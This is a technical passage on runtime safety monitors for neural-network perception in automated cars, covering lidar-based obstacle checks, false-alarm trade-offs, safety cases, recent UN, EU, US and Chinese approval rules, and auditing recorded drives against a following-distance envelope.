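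### A geometric search for missed obstacles

A monitor can have its own perception and remain verifiable if its task is narrower. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reduces the task to detecting solid objects in the car's path without classifying them. Its monitor uses an existing algorithm to follow the lidar points outward from the car. On a flat road, the line from one point to the next is nearly level. Where that line suddenly rises by more than 10°, the algorithm marks an obstacle. If the network has not reported that obstacle and the car could hit it, the monitor applies the emergency brake.

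Because the algorithm is plain geometry, Bansal and colleagues could calculate how tall an obstacle must be for guaranteed detection at each distance. This gives a speed limit. With a for the braking, L for the longest processing delay and D for the distance available for stopping, it is

v_max = √( (a·L)² + 2·a·D ) − a·L

In the simulation, with braking of 7.5 m/s² and a delay of 0.01 s, the limit was 17.71 m/s, which corresponds to a stopping distance of about 21 m. The lidar had a range of 100 m, but beyond the stopping distance its beams are too far apart to guarantee detection. With the running example's half-second response and braking of 4 m/s², the same 21 m would limit the car to about 10 m/s. The measured delays were longer than assumed. The worst cases for the two parts of the monitor add up to 0.048 s, which lowers the simulation's limit to 17.4 m/s.

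Below the limit, removing the obstacle from the network's output led to no more collisions than braking from the start. The guarantee covers stationary obstacles and those moving away from the car. In an automatic comparison on recorded drives from the Waymo Open Dataset, the algorithm detected 7,402 of 7,565 obstacles that posed a collision risk. Bansal and colleagues inspected the other 163 by hand and counted none as real misses. They attributed 153 to labels that did not fit the object and 10 to one vehicle that the algorithm had split in two. This is good evidence for the algorithm in clear weather, but the sample is less varied than its size suggests because the same vehicle can appear in many consecutive frames.

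Fog affects this monitor as well as the camera. Bansal and colleagues' rule of thumb is that haze cuts a lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog cuts it to a hundredth. The monitor is therefore least useful in some of the conditions where a camera is most likely to miss the car ahead.

*Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes a less drastic response than braking. When several perception networks disagree, a monitor excludes the inconsistent ones from the combined result. A second fallback replaces the networks with a perception system that uses no AI.

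### Leaving the ODD and meeting unfamiliar data

An ODD monitor checks driving conditions rather than individual estimates. It can check whether the weather, light, road type and vehicle state are within the limits for which engineers have evidence. It can act before perception fails, for example by slowing the following car to 17.1 m/s when fog reduces visibility to 50 m.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) points out that the limits people write down may not match the network's. In the simulated landings, for example, a monitor that checked only for daylight would have missed the sun glare. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) therefore learns the limits from data on when an object detector was reliable. It expresses them as readable rules, so engineers can also use them in a safety case.

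Out-of-distribution detection scores how unusual an image is compared with the training data, using either the image itself or the values the network computes while processing it. This can reveal a new kind of vehicle that no weather limit would catch. But the score does not measure whether the network's output is correct. A network may correctly detect a strangely painted van and miss an ordinary grey car against a grey road.

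Other monitors predict the errors directly. *TRIM* (2026) uses a lidar detector's internal values to estimate whether the detector has missed an object. The planning software would otherwise receive no sign of the miss. On the nuScenes dataset, a version that tracked these values over time distinguished failures better than one that used single frames. This fits the way many misses develop, as an object gradually disappears behind another or the weather worsens. Such a monitor is also learned, so it needs the same kind of evidence as the detector.

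| Method | Input | Output | Fallback | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preimage correction | Estimate | Riskiest state that fits it | More cautious control | The preimage omits the true state |
| Conformal shield | Image | Actions allowed in every likely state | Undefined if no action is left | The set omits the true state or blocks every action |
| Standard simplex | Estimated state | Choice of controller | Baseline controller | One wrong estimate misleads both controllers |
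| Certified control | Proposed action, signed readings | Accepted or rejected | A safer action, such as braking | Thin obstacles, or a bad certificate for a safe action |
| Geometric lidar check | Lidar points, network's detections | Missed obstacles | Emergency braking | Fog, low obstacles, phantom obstacles |
| ODD monitor | Weather, light, road, vehicle state | Inside or outside the limits | Lower speed or a controlled stop | The network fails inside the limits |
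| Out-of-distribution detector | Image or internal values | Score for unfamiliarity | Lower speed or a controlled stop | Errors on familiar data, alarms on harmless data |

### Missed alarms and needless stops

Lowering a monitor's alarm threshold catches more dangerous errors but causes more needless stops. Acting on the alarms is worthwhile if

p · d · H > f · S

where p is the number of dangerous errors per hour, d the share that the monitor catches in time, H the harm that each would cause, f the number of false alarms per hour and S the harm of a needless stop.

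Suppose dangerous errors occur once in 1,000 hours, the monitor catches 90% of them, and it raises a false alarm once in 100 hours. The car then makes about 11 needless stops for every justified one, so a justified stop must prevent at least 11 times the harm that a needless stop causes. That may well be acceptable if the alternative is a high-speed crash. But if the monitor checks ten times a second, one false alarm in 100 hours is one in 3.6 million checks. A false-alarm rate of 0.01% per check would produce 3.6 false alarms an hour.

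*RESCUE* (2026) calculated this balance for robots that handle objects. One monitor detected 87.9% of failures, but acting on its alarms would have been worthwhile only if its false-alarm rate were 1.01% or less. The actual rate was 7.25%, at a setting meant to give 5%. The highest acceptable rate would be different for a car, but a developer has to calculate it in the same way, from the consequences of the intervention as well as the accuracy of the alarm.

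Alarms must also come early enough to prevent a collision. *Dual Stress* (2026) reran 85 simulated collisions with full braking from the moment of the alarm, which prevented 82 of them. The study had not yet tested braking at moments without an alarm for comparison. Stopping a vehicle early prevents many collisions whatever the reason for stopping, so this result does not show how much the alarm's timing contributed.

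### When stopping is dangerous

Most of these fallbacks end in braking, on the assumption that a slower or stationary car is safer, which can be false when there is traffic behind. Suppose an autonomous vehicle travelling at 20 m/s brakes at 8 m/s² for a phantom obstacle and stops in 25 m. A driver behind at the same speed who reacts after 1.5 s and then brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 63 m, and will hit the vehicle if the gap was less than 38 m. If the vehicle brakes at 4 m/s² instead, a gap of about 14 m is enough. A monitor can therefore reduce the risk of a rear-end collision after a false alarm by braking gently when there is time and keeping full braking for obstacles that are already close.

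Stopping in a tunnel, on a level crossing or in the fast lane in fog creates a new hazard even if nobody is close behind. *Evaluation of Remote Driver Performance in Urban Environment Operational Design Domains* (2025) describes two responses when a vehicle can no longer meet the requirements of its ODD. It can continue with reduced functions, or move to a minimal risk condition, typically a stop in the safest place it can reach. Reaching the hard shoulder may require a lane change, and the car needs perception to check that the lane is free. If the alarm was about perception, the car may have to choose between stopping where it is and relying on the suspect component to change lanes.

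*From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) cites work by Lee and colleagues showing that the timing of the stopping manoeuvre and the way the vehicle stops affect safety after a fault. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) examined simulated drives in which a monitor had to recognise that the car could no longer complete its route safely. Late or absent detection contributed to 30% of the unsuccessful drives, but most of the failures occurred after the fallback had started, because it could not always recover in dense traffic.

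Bansal and colleagues' monitor avoids part of this problem by limiting its guarantee to obstacles that the network fails to report. If a deer jumps into the road and the network misses it, the monitor brakes. Once the network detects the deer, the monitor returns control to the main software, even if the car then hits the deer. It does not intervene further because swerving or braking harder might cause a worse crash with another vehicle, and it cannot compare the two outcomes.

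## What approval rules and standards require

In most countries, an approval authority must accept the proofs, error bounds and monitors for a car as sufficient before the manufacturer may sell it. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the federal regulator can order a recall if it later finds a safety defect.

No road regulator has yet required a formal proof for approval or set a general limit on the error in an estimated gap. The newest rules require the manufacturer to argue that its vehicle is safe enough, and largely let the manufacturer choose the evidence.

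### What an assessor examines

The EU application form under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) requires a manufacturer to give the assessor a description of the ODD, the sensors and their positions on the vehicle, how the system detects and responds to objects, and what it does when something fails. The manufacturer must also explain how it chose its test scenarios, state its acceptance criteria and show that the system meets them. It must include its own statement that the vehicle is free from unreasonable risks.

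A risk is unreasonable under this regulation if the overall risk to occupants and other road users is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in a comparable service and situation. The regulation also lists missed and false detections, fog, rain, shadows and sunlight among the hazards that can arise without any fault in the vehicle. A network that misses the lead car is therefore a safety problem in law even if it is working as designed.

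Formal evidence fits best under the acceptance criteria. A manufacturer could adopt the RSS distance as a criterion and submit a proof that its controller keeps that distance for every estimate that a perception contract allows. An assessor could rerun the proof in the same software, but would need separate evidence that the perception system conforms to the contract.

### One branch of a safety case

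A safety case consists of claims, evidence for them, and an argument that connects the two. Take the claim that the following car keeps to the gap rule at 20 m/s in dry daylight, where the rule requires a true gap of 40.4 m or a proper response. With the numbers from earlier examples, and assuming that the car measures speeds exactly, one branch could look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | What rests on judgement |
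|---|---|---|
| 1. Keeping to the rule prevents rear-end collisions | A machine-checked proof | Whether lead cars really never brake harder than 8 m/s² |
| 2. The controller keeps to the rule if the estimated gap is never more than 5 m too long | A proof for a car that keeps a measured gap of 45.4 m | Whether the model of the brakes and the response time fits the real car |
| 3. The error stays within 5 m throughout at least 99% of ten-second drives | A conformal bound from 999 labelled drives | Whether the drives represent the ODD, and whether the labels are right |
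| 4. The other 1% is tolerable | A runtime monitor, and data on how rarely lead cars brake hard | Almost everything |
| 5. The car drives only in the conditions covered | An ODD monitor and a record of software versions | Whether the monitor can recognise a wet road or a dirty lens |

Claims 1 and 2 are mathematical, so an assessor who accepts their assumptions must accept their conclusions. Claim 3 is statistical, and the labels it relies on also need checking, since even the public KITTI labels were inconsistent in most of the recordings that STPL's developers examined.

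Claim 4 is the weakest. It has to cover the ten-second periods in which the error exceeds 5 m, which can average up to 3.6 an hour. If the lead car braked hard in one period out of 100,000, independently of these errors, the two would coincide about once in 28,000 hours, or two million kilometres. But rain can cause both perception errors and sudden braking, so they would probably coincide more often. No proof can determine how much more often, or whether the resulting risk is acceptable.

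The proofs still help the assessor by supplying much of the link between perception and vehicle safety that Salay and colleagues found missing. The remaining questions are specific ones about brakes, data and weather.

### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29) adopted two parallel sets of rules for automated driving systems, because its members belong to different treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement, whose parties recognise each other's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement, which also includes countries without an approval system, such as the United States. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each party to the 1998 agreement is expected to start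 incorporating some or all of such a regulation into its own law. If a party cannot, it must give the reason in writing.

Regulation No. 185 is due to take effect at the end of January 2027. According to the treaty notification of 30 July from the United Nations (2026), it counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the parties object within six months, and enters into force on the day of adoption. UN News reported in June that the new rules would apply after about a month, which does not fit this procedure.

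The rules have five main parts:

- Safety management system: the manufacturer must have processes for managing safety over the system's whole life, and auditors examine them.
- Testing: the manufacturer must test in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and show that each test environment is credible.
- Safety case: the manufacturer must submit claims, arguments and evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk.
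- In-service monitoring and reporting: the manufacturer must watch its vehicles after sale and report specified events.
- Data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD): each vehicle must record safety-relevant data.

The co-chair of the group that drafted the rules told WP.29 that they rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. The session report appears in *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), an entry on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations.

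The benchmark is a competent and careful human driver. Proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* treats this driver as a general point of comparison. Manufacturers would explain how they apply the benchmark, and no approach would count as better than the others. They could therefore use crash statistics, a model such as RSS, a proof or a combination. The benchmark applies to driving as a whole, so it does not translate directly into a permitted miss rate for a detector.

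The debate about perception, both before and after adoption, was mostly about which objects matter. The draft already listed animal behaviours in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists. When the organisation Sentient Futures proposed including animals in the definition of other road users, some experts asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects. Another proposal, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, would add children and animals to the examples of safety-relevant objects, including those under the vehicle. These lists help an assessor check that a safety case covers all the relevant objects, but they don't specify how far away the car must detect a child or how wrong its estimate of the distance may be.

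The requirement for credible test environments could become regulators' main way to examine perception. An assessor could ask for the same scenes in simulation and on a track, then check whether the network makes the same errors in both.

### Guidance that arrives after the rules

A separate guidance document is meant to help authorities apply these general requirements consistently. The May 2026 draft creates no new obligations, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). It explains how to structure a safety case and how authorities can run confirmatory tests, which check the manufacturer's claims. WP.29 was to consider a revised version as an informal paper at its session of 16 to 20 November 2026. A vote is possible in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Regulation No. 185 could therefore be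 in force for about two months before the guidance is official.

A British paper of September 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), identifies requirements in the text that have no matching assessment provision, and assessment provisions that have no matching requirement. If a requirement comes with no way of assessing it, two authorities can reasonably reach different verdicts on the same car.

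Three other proposals bear directly on learned perception:

- The United Kingdom and its approval authority have considered approving an automated driving system as a separate unit, which a supplier could sell to several carmakers. This would avoid repeated assessments. But a network that is accurate enough for a car that brakes at 6 m/s² may not be for one that brakes at 4. The British paper suggests validating the system in the vehicles themselves.
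- The Netherlands has proposed auditing how a company manages its AI, including its data and its testing, and avoiding a new approval for each updated model. Good management makes bad updates less likely, but somebody would still have to measure the conformance of each retrained network.
- Japan wants to examine end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decision-making. GlobalAutoRegs lists its concerns, which include the difficulty of finding the cause of an accident. Such a model need not produce an estimated gap at all, in which case an assessor has nothing to compare with the true gap and can only judge the driving.

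### What the UN rules make manufacturers report and record

Manufacturers must report "critical" and "significant" occurrences to the authorities, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. The draft guidance adds report templates and thresholds for classifying an occurrence as critical. A weakness in perception that has not yet hurt anyone is harder to recognise than a collision.

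Suppose a fleet's records show that the detector is often late to detect motorcycles at dusk. Under one proposal for the guidance, this limitation would be reportable if it affects the system's ability to drive within its declared ODD and either presents an unreasonable risk or goes beyond the expected variation. The engineering body SAE suggested a narrower wording, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), under which a limitation is reportable only if an analysis of frequency and severity shows an unreasonable risk. This would spare authorities many harmless reports. But the manufacturer does the analysis, and it has the least data on rare failures, for which early reports would help most.

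The DSSAD records individual events. Earlier recommendations listed by GlobalAutoRegs would require it to make a time-stamped entry whenever the system switches on or off, leaves its ODD or starts a fallback. It would also store a continuous series of vehicle movements and sensor data around a trigger such as a collision.

An amendment proposed late, in May 2026, set the interval for visual images at 7 s before to 7 s after the trigger, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The working party adopted a revised version. A car moving at 20 m/s travels 140 m in the seven seconds before the trigger. Images from those seconds are enough to show how the following car approached a collision, but not always when perception began to fail. In the 16-second miss that Kaul and colleagues found, the failure would have started nine seconds before the first stored image. Checking a recording against the safety envelope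 also requires the car's own estimates, because the images do not show what the software calculated from them.

The same amendment included a table on fallback to a "mitigated risk condition", the UN counterpart of the minimal risk condition. The table set a deceleration of 4 m/s², the same braking as in the running example.

### The European Union's narrower approval

Regulation 2022/1426 has allowed approval of fully automated vehicles since 2022, but only for transport within a predefined area, transport on fixed routes between hubs, and automated valet parking. A small-series scheme also limits each vehicle type to 1,500 registrations a year in the EU. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) began to lift this limit for valet parking systems in March 2026 and added detailed rules for them.

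These rules set the most specific detection requirements in the EU texts. The car may drive at no more than 30 km/h and must avoid every collision with road users or obstacles that cut in, cross or stand in its path. The manufacturer declares a "smallest relevant object", the smallest vulnerable road user that the car can detect and react to. Testers place this object in up to eight positions along the route, such as behind a curve or at the top of a ramp, and check that the car stops and later drives on. The approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria.

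The definition is partly circular, because the system's own ability determines the size of the object. A manufacturer whose sensors miss a crawling toddler could declare a taller child, and the authority would have to recognise that the test should also cover toddlers. Eight passes are also weak statistical evidence. Even if they were independent random trials, they would be compatible with a failure rate as high as 31% at 95% confidence. The positions are chosen to be difficult rather than at random, so the test is more useful for finding design faults than for estimating a failure rate.

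### Self-certification in the United States

US law has no approval step in which a manufacturer would have to submit a safety case. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the federal safety standards, none of which sets a performance level for learned perception. NHTSA relies heavily on crash reports to find possible defects. NHTSA's *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (2026) describes the current duties, which apply if the system was engaged during the crash or in the 30 s before it:

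| Deadline | Crashes to report |
|---|---|
| Five days after the company learns of the crash | Somebody died or went to hospital, an air bag opened, a vehicle needed towing, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user |
| The 15th of the following month | Other crashes with property damage, if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, no other vehicle was involved, or the automated vehicle hit something |

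NHTSA expects about 5,425 reportable crashes of automated driving systems a year, 2,810 of them in the five-day group. The deadlines are short and the criteria easy to apply, but only crashes have to be reported. If the following car fails to detect the lead car for 3.6 s and then brakes at 4.5 m/s² just in time, nobody has to report it, although the perception failure is the same as in a crash.

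This may change in part, because in July 2026 NHTSA began collecting comments on new voluntary guidance that could include chapters on safety cases and advanced testing methods. The comment period runs until July 2027. Even if finalized, the guidance would not require anyone to produce a safety case.

### China's mandatory standard

China has moved from a voluntary standard to a binding one, GB 44721-2026, which it published on 30 July 2026 (SESEC, *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System*, 2026). The standard covers passenger and goods vehicles at Level 3, where a person must take over on request, and Level 4, where the system needs no such help within its ODD. It does not cover automated parking. New vehicle types must comply from 1 July 2027 and all types from 1 July 2028, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

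A Chinese representative told the UN working party in January that the national rule builds on the UN draft and adds more detailed provisions. In March, before the rule's final publication, IGARR's *China* (2026) described it as combining an assessment of the safety case with conformity tests. Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reports that manufacturers must also run simulation, field and road tests during development. China thus uses the argument-based approach of the UN rules but gives official tests more weight in the decision.

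### What technical standards ask of learned components

Engineers usually work from technical standards, which are voluntary unless a law or a contract refers to them. An authority may accept compliance with them as evidence of good practice. Three standards deal with hazards that occur even when nothing is broken, or with learned components in particular.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers the "safety of the intended functionality". It sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Developers must reduce the known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones. They look for triggering conditions, such as a bank of fog in which the detector loses the lead car, and then either improve the system or restrict its ODD. They must also justify an acceptance criterion and a validation target (for example, a number of test hours without a certain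 failure), for which the standard supplies no values.

ISO/PAS 8800 followed in December 2024 and applies specifically to AI in road vehicles. It requires developers to derive the AI component's safety requirements from the vehicle's, which is the purpose of an error budget. Developers must also specify, check and maintain datasets like any other part of the design. They must build a safety argument for the component and keep it valid after deployment. A perception contract would be a natural way to record the derived requirement, but the specification does not prescribe one.

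UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, centers on the safety case for the whole autonomous product. Much of it lists topics the case must address, including gaps in training data, unusual objects and the effect of retraining. An independent assessor checks that the case covers them and that its argument is coherent. The standard also calls for safety performance indicators, which show during operation whether the case's claims are still true. Like IEEE 2846, it leaves the thresholds to the developer.

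In all three, a formal proof is one possible kind of evidence, so a developer can comply without proving anything about its network. Nearly all developers will have to do so, because their networks are too large for verifiers to handle.

### Aviation asks for bounds

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) comes closest to asking for a number. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, EASA asks applicants for quantifiable generalisation bounds, which limit how much worse a network may perform on new data than on the data used in development. The Hoeffding allowance in the landing study by Li and colleagues is a simple bound of this kind. The applicant still chooses the performance measure and must show that the resulting value is good enough for the aircraft.

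In a 2023 report with the manufacturer Collins Aerospace, EASA also explored how formal methods could support the approval of a network that estimates the remaining life of a mechanical bearing. The network's inputs are a modest number of quantities derived from sensors, so the problem of relating a camera image to the real scene does not arise.

None of these rules were final at the end of 2025. EASA had opened consultation on its first regulatory proposal on trustworthy AI that November. SAE and its European counterpart EUROCAE were still drafting a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324, for networks that stop learning before they enter service. The standard describes a development process, so an applicant could use it to work out how to justify an error bound, but not how small the bound must be.

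### Safety cases against fixed tests

Fixed tests have an advantage over safety cases because every manufacturer faces the same test and anyone can repeat it. UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021 for automated lane keeping on motorways, shows how precise they can be. Its original version covered speeds up to 60 km/h and required a gap of at least 26.7 m at that speed, while the running example's RSS parameters would require 30.2 m. It also required sensors to detect road users up to at least 46 m ahead. This numerical requirement for perception sets a detection range but doesn't limit error, so a system that reports a car at 51 m when it is 46 m away has still detected it.

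The same regulation requires the system to avoid a collision with a car that cuts in, if the time to collision exceeds

v_rel / (2 · 6) + 0.35 s

where v_rel is the closing speed in m/s. If the newcomer is 10 m/s slower, the limit is 1.18 s, or a gap of about 12 m. An assessor can measure this on a track in an afternoon.

Learned perception is unusually likely to pass such tests without being safe. A developer who knows the dummy, the track and the lighting can collect training images of all three, and passing is then weak evidence that the system would detect a muddy trailer at dusk. More tests reduce the problem but cannot remove it, because nobody can list every way a car ahead might look. The European Commission said it required documentation in addition to tests because these systems are complex.

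A safety case can include evidence that tests leave out, such as proofs, but the manufacturer writes it and wants a particular conclusion. In 2006 an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died, although a safety case for that type of aircraft had recently been completed. The official review found that those involved in the safety case had already assumed the aircraft was safe and had missed the danger that destroyed it. A safety case for a perception system could fail in the same way if the manufacturer starts with the average detection rate and looks for an argument that it is sufficient.

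Assessors also need the skill and time to find the weak step in a long technical argument. Under the 1958 agreement, countries generally have to recognise each other's approvals, so the least demanding authority could in effect decide for all of them. A shared list of minimum tests limits how far standards can fall.

The two approaches work best when the tests check the claims that the argument relies on. For the following car, the proof depends on the claim that the estimated gap is never more than 5 m too long. The authority could test this with an instrumented lead car, in weather and on roads that the manufacturer did not select. If 300 independent encounters, drawn at random from the ODD, produced no larger error, the authority could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such encounters produce one. This would be far from enough to establish that the car is safe.

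## Checking recorded drives against the envelope

An authority can use an instrumented lead car to test whether the estimated gap is ever more than 5 m too long, but ordinary traffic carries no instruments. To find out whether a car kept to its envelope there, engineers have to work from recordings, in four steps:

1. Select the recordings and align their clocks.
2. Reconstruct where the vehicles and people really were.
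3. Evaluate the rules on the reconstruction.
4. Trace each violation to perception, planning, control or another road user.

### Selecting and aligning the recordings

Drives with a collision or a sudden fallback are easy to find, because such events trigger the on-board recorder, the DSSAD. But if a car never detects a pedestrian and misses her by half a metre, it doesn't brake and nothing triggers the recorder. Engineers therefore need a random sample of ordinary driving as well, with its sensor data, and the manufacturer has to arrange in advance for this to be stored. They also need the sample to estimate how often violations occur.

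The recordings then need a common clock. If a roadside camera's clock is 0.1 s off the car's, a car at 20 m/s appears 2 m from its true position. The offset matters less when a sensor on the car measures the gap directly, because the error then depends only on the closing speed. At 5 m/s, it is 0.5 m. Engineers can align two recordings using an event that appears in both, such as the brake lights coming on, but a camera that takes ten images a second can time the event only to within 0.1 s.

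### A missed car leaves a clean log

The car's own estimates are the easiest data to check, but they are the least suitable because they include the network's errors. If the network misses the lead car for 3.6 s, the log contains 36 frames with an empty lane. The distance rule applies only when a vehicle is ahead, so all 36 frames satisfy it, and by a wider margin than if the network had detected the lead car at 41 m.

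If the network detects the lead car again at 14 m, the log shows a car suddenly appearing, which a consistency check can flag. If the lead car turns off before then, the log contains no sign of the error. Counting logged violations can even favour the worse of two software versions, because the version that misses more cars records fewer short gaps.

A wrong distance has a similar effect, as when an estimate of 55 m for a true gap of 50 m made an unsafe gap look safe. To find either error, engineers need an account of the scene that doesn't depend on what the network reported at the time.

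### Recovering ground truth afterwards

An on-board detector must produce its output within a fraction of a second, using only the frames it has received so far. Software that runs after the drive can also use later frames, in which the object may be closer or visible from another side. In *Offboard 3D Object Detection from Point Cloud Sequences*, Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2021) used later frames in a labelling system for the driverless taxi company Waymo. The system detects objects from several lidar frames at once, then refines each detection with the points the lidar collected from that object over time. They report that its labels are on par with human ones. Engineers could use such a system to follow the lead car back from the frame at 14 m through the 3.6 s in which the network missed it.

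A later system, *DetZero* (2023), produced better labels than the average human on five recordings from the Waymo Open Dataset. But in a separate experiment, after training on 79 recordings, it labelled fewer pedestrians in another 719 than people did. The pedestrians it missed included hard cases far from the car. This is a serious weakness for an audit, because the on-board detector also struggles with distant pedestrians, and if both systems miss the same person, comparing them won't reveal the error.

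Relabelling is one of four common remedies, and all of them leave some error:

| Source | What it can recover | Error that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Offline relabelling | Objects that the network detected late or lost for a while | Objects that are unclear in every frame |
| Another sensor on the car | Objects that the camera missed but a laser or radar picked up | Fog or spray that affects both sensors, and poor alignment between them |
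| Human labels | Objects that people recognise and software does not | Inconsistent labels, rough distances, high cost |
| Outside cameras | The vehicle's behaviour, without any of its own data | Few locations, rough distances, and no record of the vehicle's estimates |

Combining sources helps most when they fail for different reasons. If the on-board network misses 10% of objects and the relabelling software misses 5%, only 0.5% of objects would be missing from both, provided their errors are independent. The figure could be as high as 5% if both tend to miss the same distant or half-hidden objects.

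Engineers can measure the remaining error in distance on a few test drives where the lead car carries a precise positioning system. The result applies to ordinary drives only if the conditions are similar.

### When the margin is smaller than the error

Suppose a reconstruction gives gaps of 46, 43, 41 and 42 m at four successive moments. For simplicity, the safe distance stays at 40.4 m, although in practice engineers would recalculate it from the two speeds at each moment. The smallest margin is 41 − 40.4 = 0.6 m, which is the robustness value, so the drive appears to satisfy the rule.

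If the reconstruction can be wrong by 2 m either way, each margin becomes a range:

| Reconstructed gap | Margin | Possible margin | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46 m | 5.6 m | 3.6 to 7.6 m | Satisfied |
| 43 m | 2.6 m | 0.6 to 4.6 m | Satisfied |
| 41 m | 0.6 m | −1.4 to 2.6 m | Undecided |
| 42 m | 1.6 m | −0.4 to 3.6 m | Undecided |

The robustness value of the whole drive lies between −1.4 m and 2.6 m, so the verdict on the drive is "undecided". In general, with a calculated robustness value q and an error of at most E, a three-valued verdict is:

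- satisfied if q − E ≥ 0
- violated if q + E < 0
- undecided otherwise

A single clear violation is enough to show that a drive broke an "always" rule. If one of the reconstructed gaps had been 38 m, the true gap would have been at most 40 m, and the drive would have violated the rule whatever happened at the other moments.

Errors in speed also affect the verdict. At 20 m/s, each extra 0.1 m/s of the follower's own speed adds nearly 0.6 m to the safe distance, which is almost the whole margin in the example. A firm verdict here requires an accurate speedometer as well as accurate distances.

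Undecided drives should remain a separate category in the results. If 950 of 1,000 drives satisfy the rule, 10 violate it and 40 are undecided, the violation rate in the sample is between 1% and 5%. Counting the 40 as satisfying the rule would give 1%, and this choice could hide more violations as the reconstruction gets worse.

A verdict can also be undecided because the recording ends too soon, a problem that a longer recording would solve but a better reconstruction would not. Goyal and colleagues count a finite recording as a violation only if every possible continuation would also violate the formula. If a recording stops 0.3 s after a cut-in and the follower has not yet braked, the follower still has 0.2 s to comply.

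A recording can also miss changes between samples. Suppose the example has one reading a second and the gap can change at up to 3 m/s. Between the readings of 41 m and 42 m, the gap could have fallen to 40 m and recovered, so the rule would be undecided even if every reading were exact. With ten readings a second, the gap can dip by at most 0.15 m between two equal readings, which the 0.6 m margin covers. A half-second deadline also needs frequent samples, because one reading a second cannot show whether the car braked after 0.4 s or 0.9 s.

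### Tracing a late response to its source

The response rule gives the follower half a second to start braking at 4 m/s² or more after another car cuts in too close. Suppose a car moves into the lane 20 m ahead, with both cars at 20 m/s, and engineers reconstruct the following sequence:

| Event | Time after the cut-in |
|---|---|
| The newcomer enters the lane | 0 s |
| Perception reports the newcomer in the lane | 0.3 s |
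| The planner requests braking | 0.4 s |
| Braking reaches 4 m/s² | 0.7 s |

In the car's own log, the cut-in happens at 0.3 s and the brakes respond 0.4 s later, so the car complies with the rule. In the reconstruction, the delay is 0.7 s, which violates it. The violation is still certain if the reconstructed time of the cut-in could be off by 0.1 s either way, but not if it could be off by 0.3 s, because the true delay could then have been as short as 0.4 s.

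The rule sets a single 0.5 s deadline for the whole car, so engineers have to divide that time among the components before they can tell which ones caused the delay. If they allow 0.2 s for perception, 0.1 s for planning and 0.2 s for the brakes, then perception and the brakes were each 0.1 s late. Both need to be faster, because correcting only one would still leave a response time of 0.6 s.

Another way to find the cause is to rerun the planner with the reconstructed positions in place of the original estimates. If it now requests braking in time, perception caused the delay. This works well for the first moments after the change. Later, other drivers would have reacted to the earlier braking, and the recording does not show how.

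The newcomer caused the short gap and the follower responded late, so an accurate account records both faults. If the follower had responded in time and the cars had still collided, only the newcomer would be at fault.

### Traffic rules applied to recorded traffic

Researchers have tested formal rules mainly on public recordings of human drivers. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* used recordings of dense traffic at a merge in Germany and another in China. It turned each rule into an automaton, a program that changes state as the recording plays and registers any violation. The first purpose was to validate the rules, because if careful drivers keep breaking a rule, its formula or parameters may be wrong.

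*Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) checked Waymo's public motion data against the speed limit and a safe following distance. Drivers frequently broke both rules, but they broke the following distance more often and by more. The study used one sample a second, which is enough to compare the two rules but could miss short violations. Maierhofer and colleagues' motorway rule for following distance is far more permissive than the running example's, yet 37% of the recorded vehicles broke it.

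An ordinary robustness value measures only the present margin, so a car 1 m outside the minimum distance gets the same value whether it is closing at 5 m/s or falling back. *Model Predictive Robustness of Signal Temporal Logic Predicates* (2022) addresses this by sampling 1,000 trajectories that the car could follow over the next 1.5 s. It applies the method to German motorway rules on the highD recordings, at 25 steps a second.

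All these datasets contain vehicle positions, which can show whether a rule is realistic. Without a record of what an automated car's perception estimated while driving, they can't show which component would have caused the car to break the rule.

### Finding the faulty component in CARLA

In a simulator, engineers have the true positions and the estimates. Goyal and colleagues used the CARLA simulator to test InterFuser, a publicly available AI driving system, on a three-lane motorway with two other cars. They generated 144 traffic situations, ran each in two kinds of weather, and checked a contract for each component on all 288 recordings. InterFuser's car crashed in 62 of them.

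The perception contract was the 2 m limit on position error. For the control contract, danger meant that the estimates placed the nearest car ahead within the braking distance plus 1 m. A violation early in a drive may have nothing to do with a crash later on, so Goyal and colleagues also looked separately at the last unbroken period of danger before each crash:

| Contract | Recordings with a violation | Crashes with a violation in the final period of danger |
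|---|---|---|
| Perception: the estimated positions are close enough | 169 | 58 |
| Control: the car brakes if the estimates indicate danger | 127 | 52 |
| Whole vehicle: the car brakes if it is in danger | 151 | 57 |
| Surroundings: a safe distance does not suddenly become unsafe | 146 | 0 |

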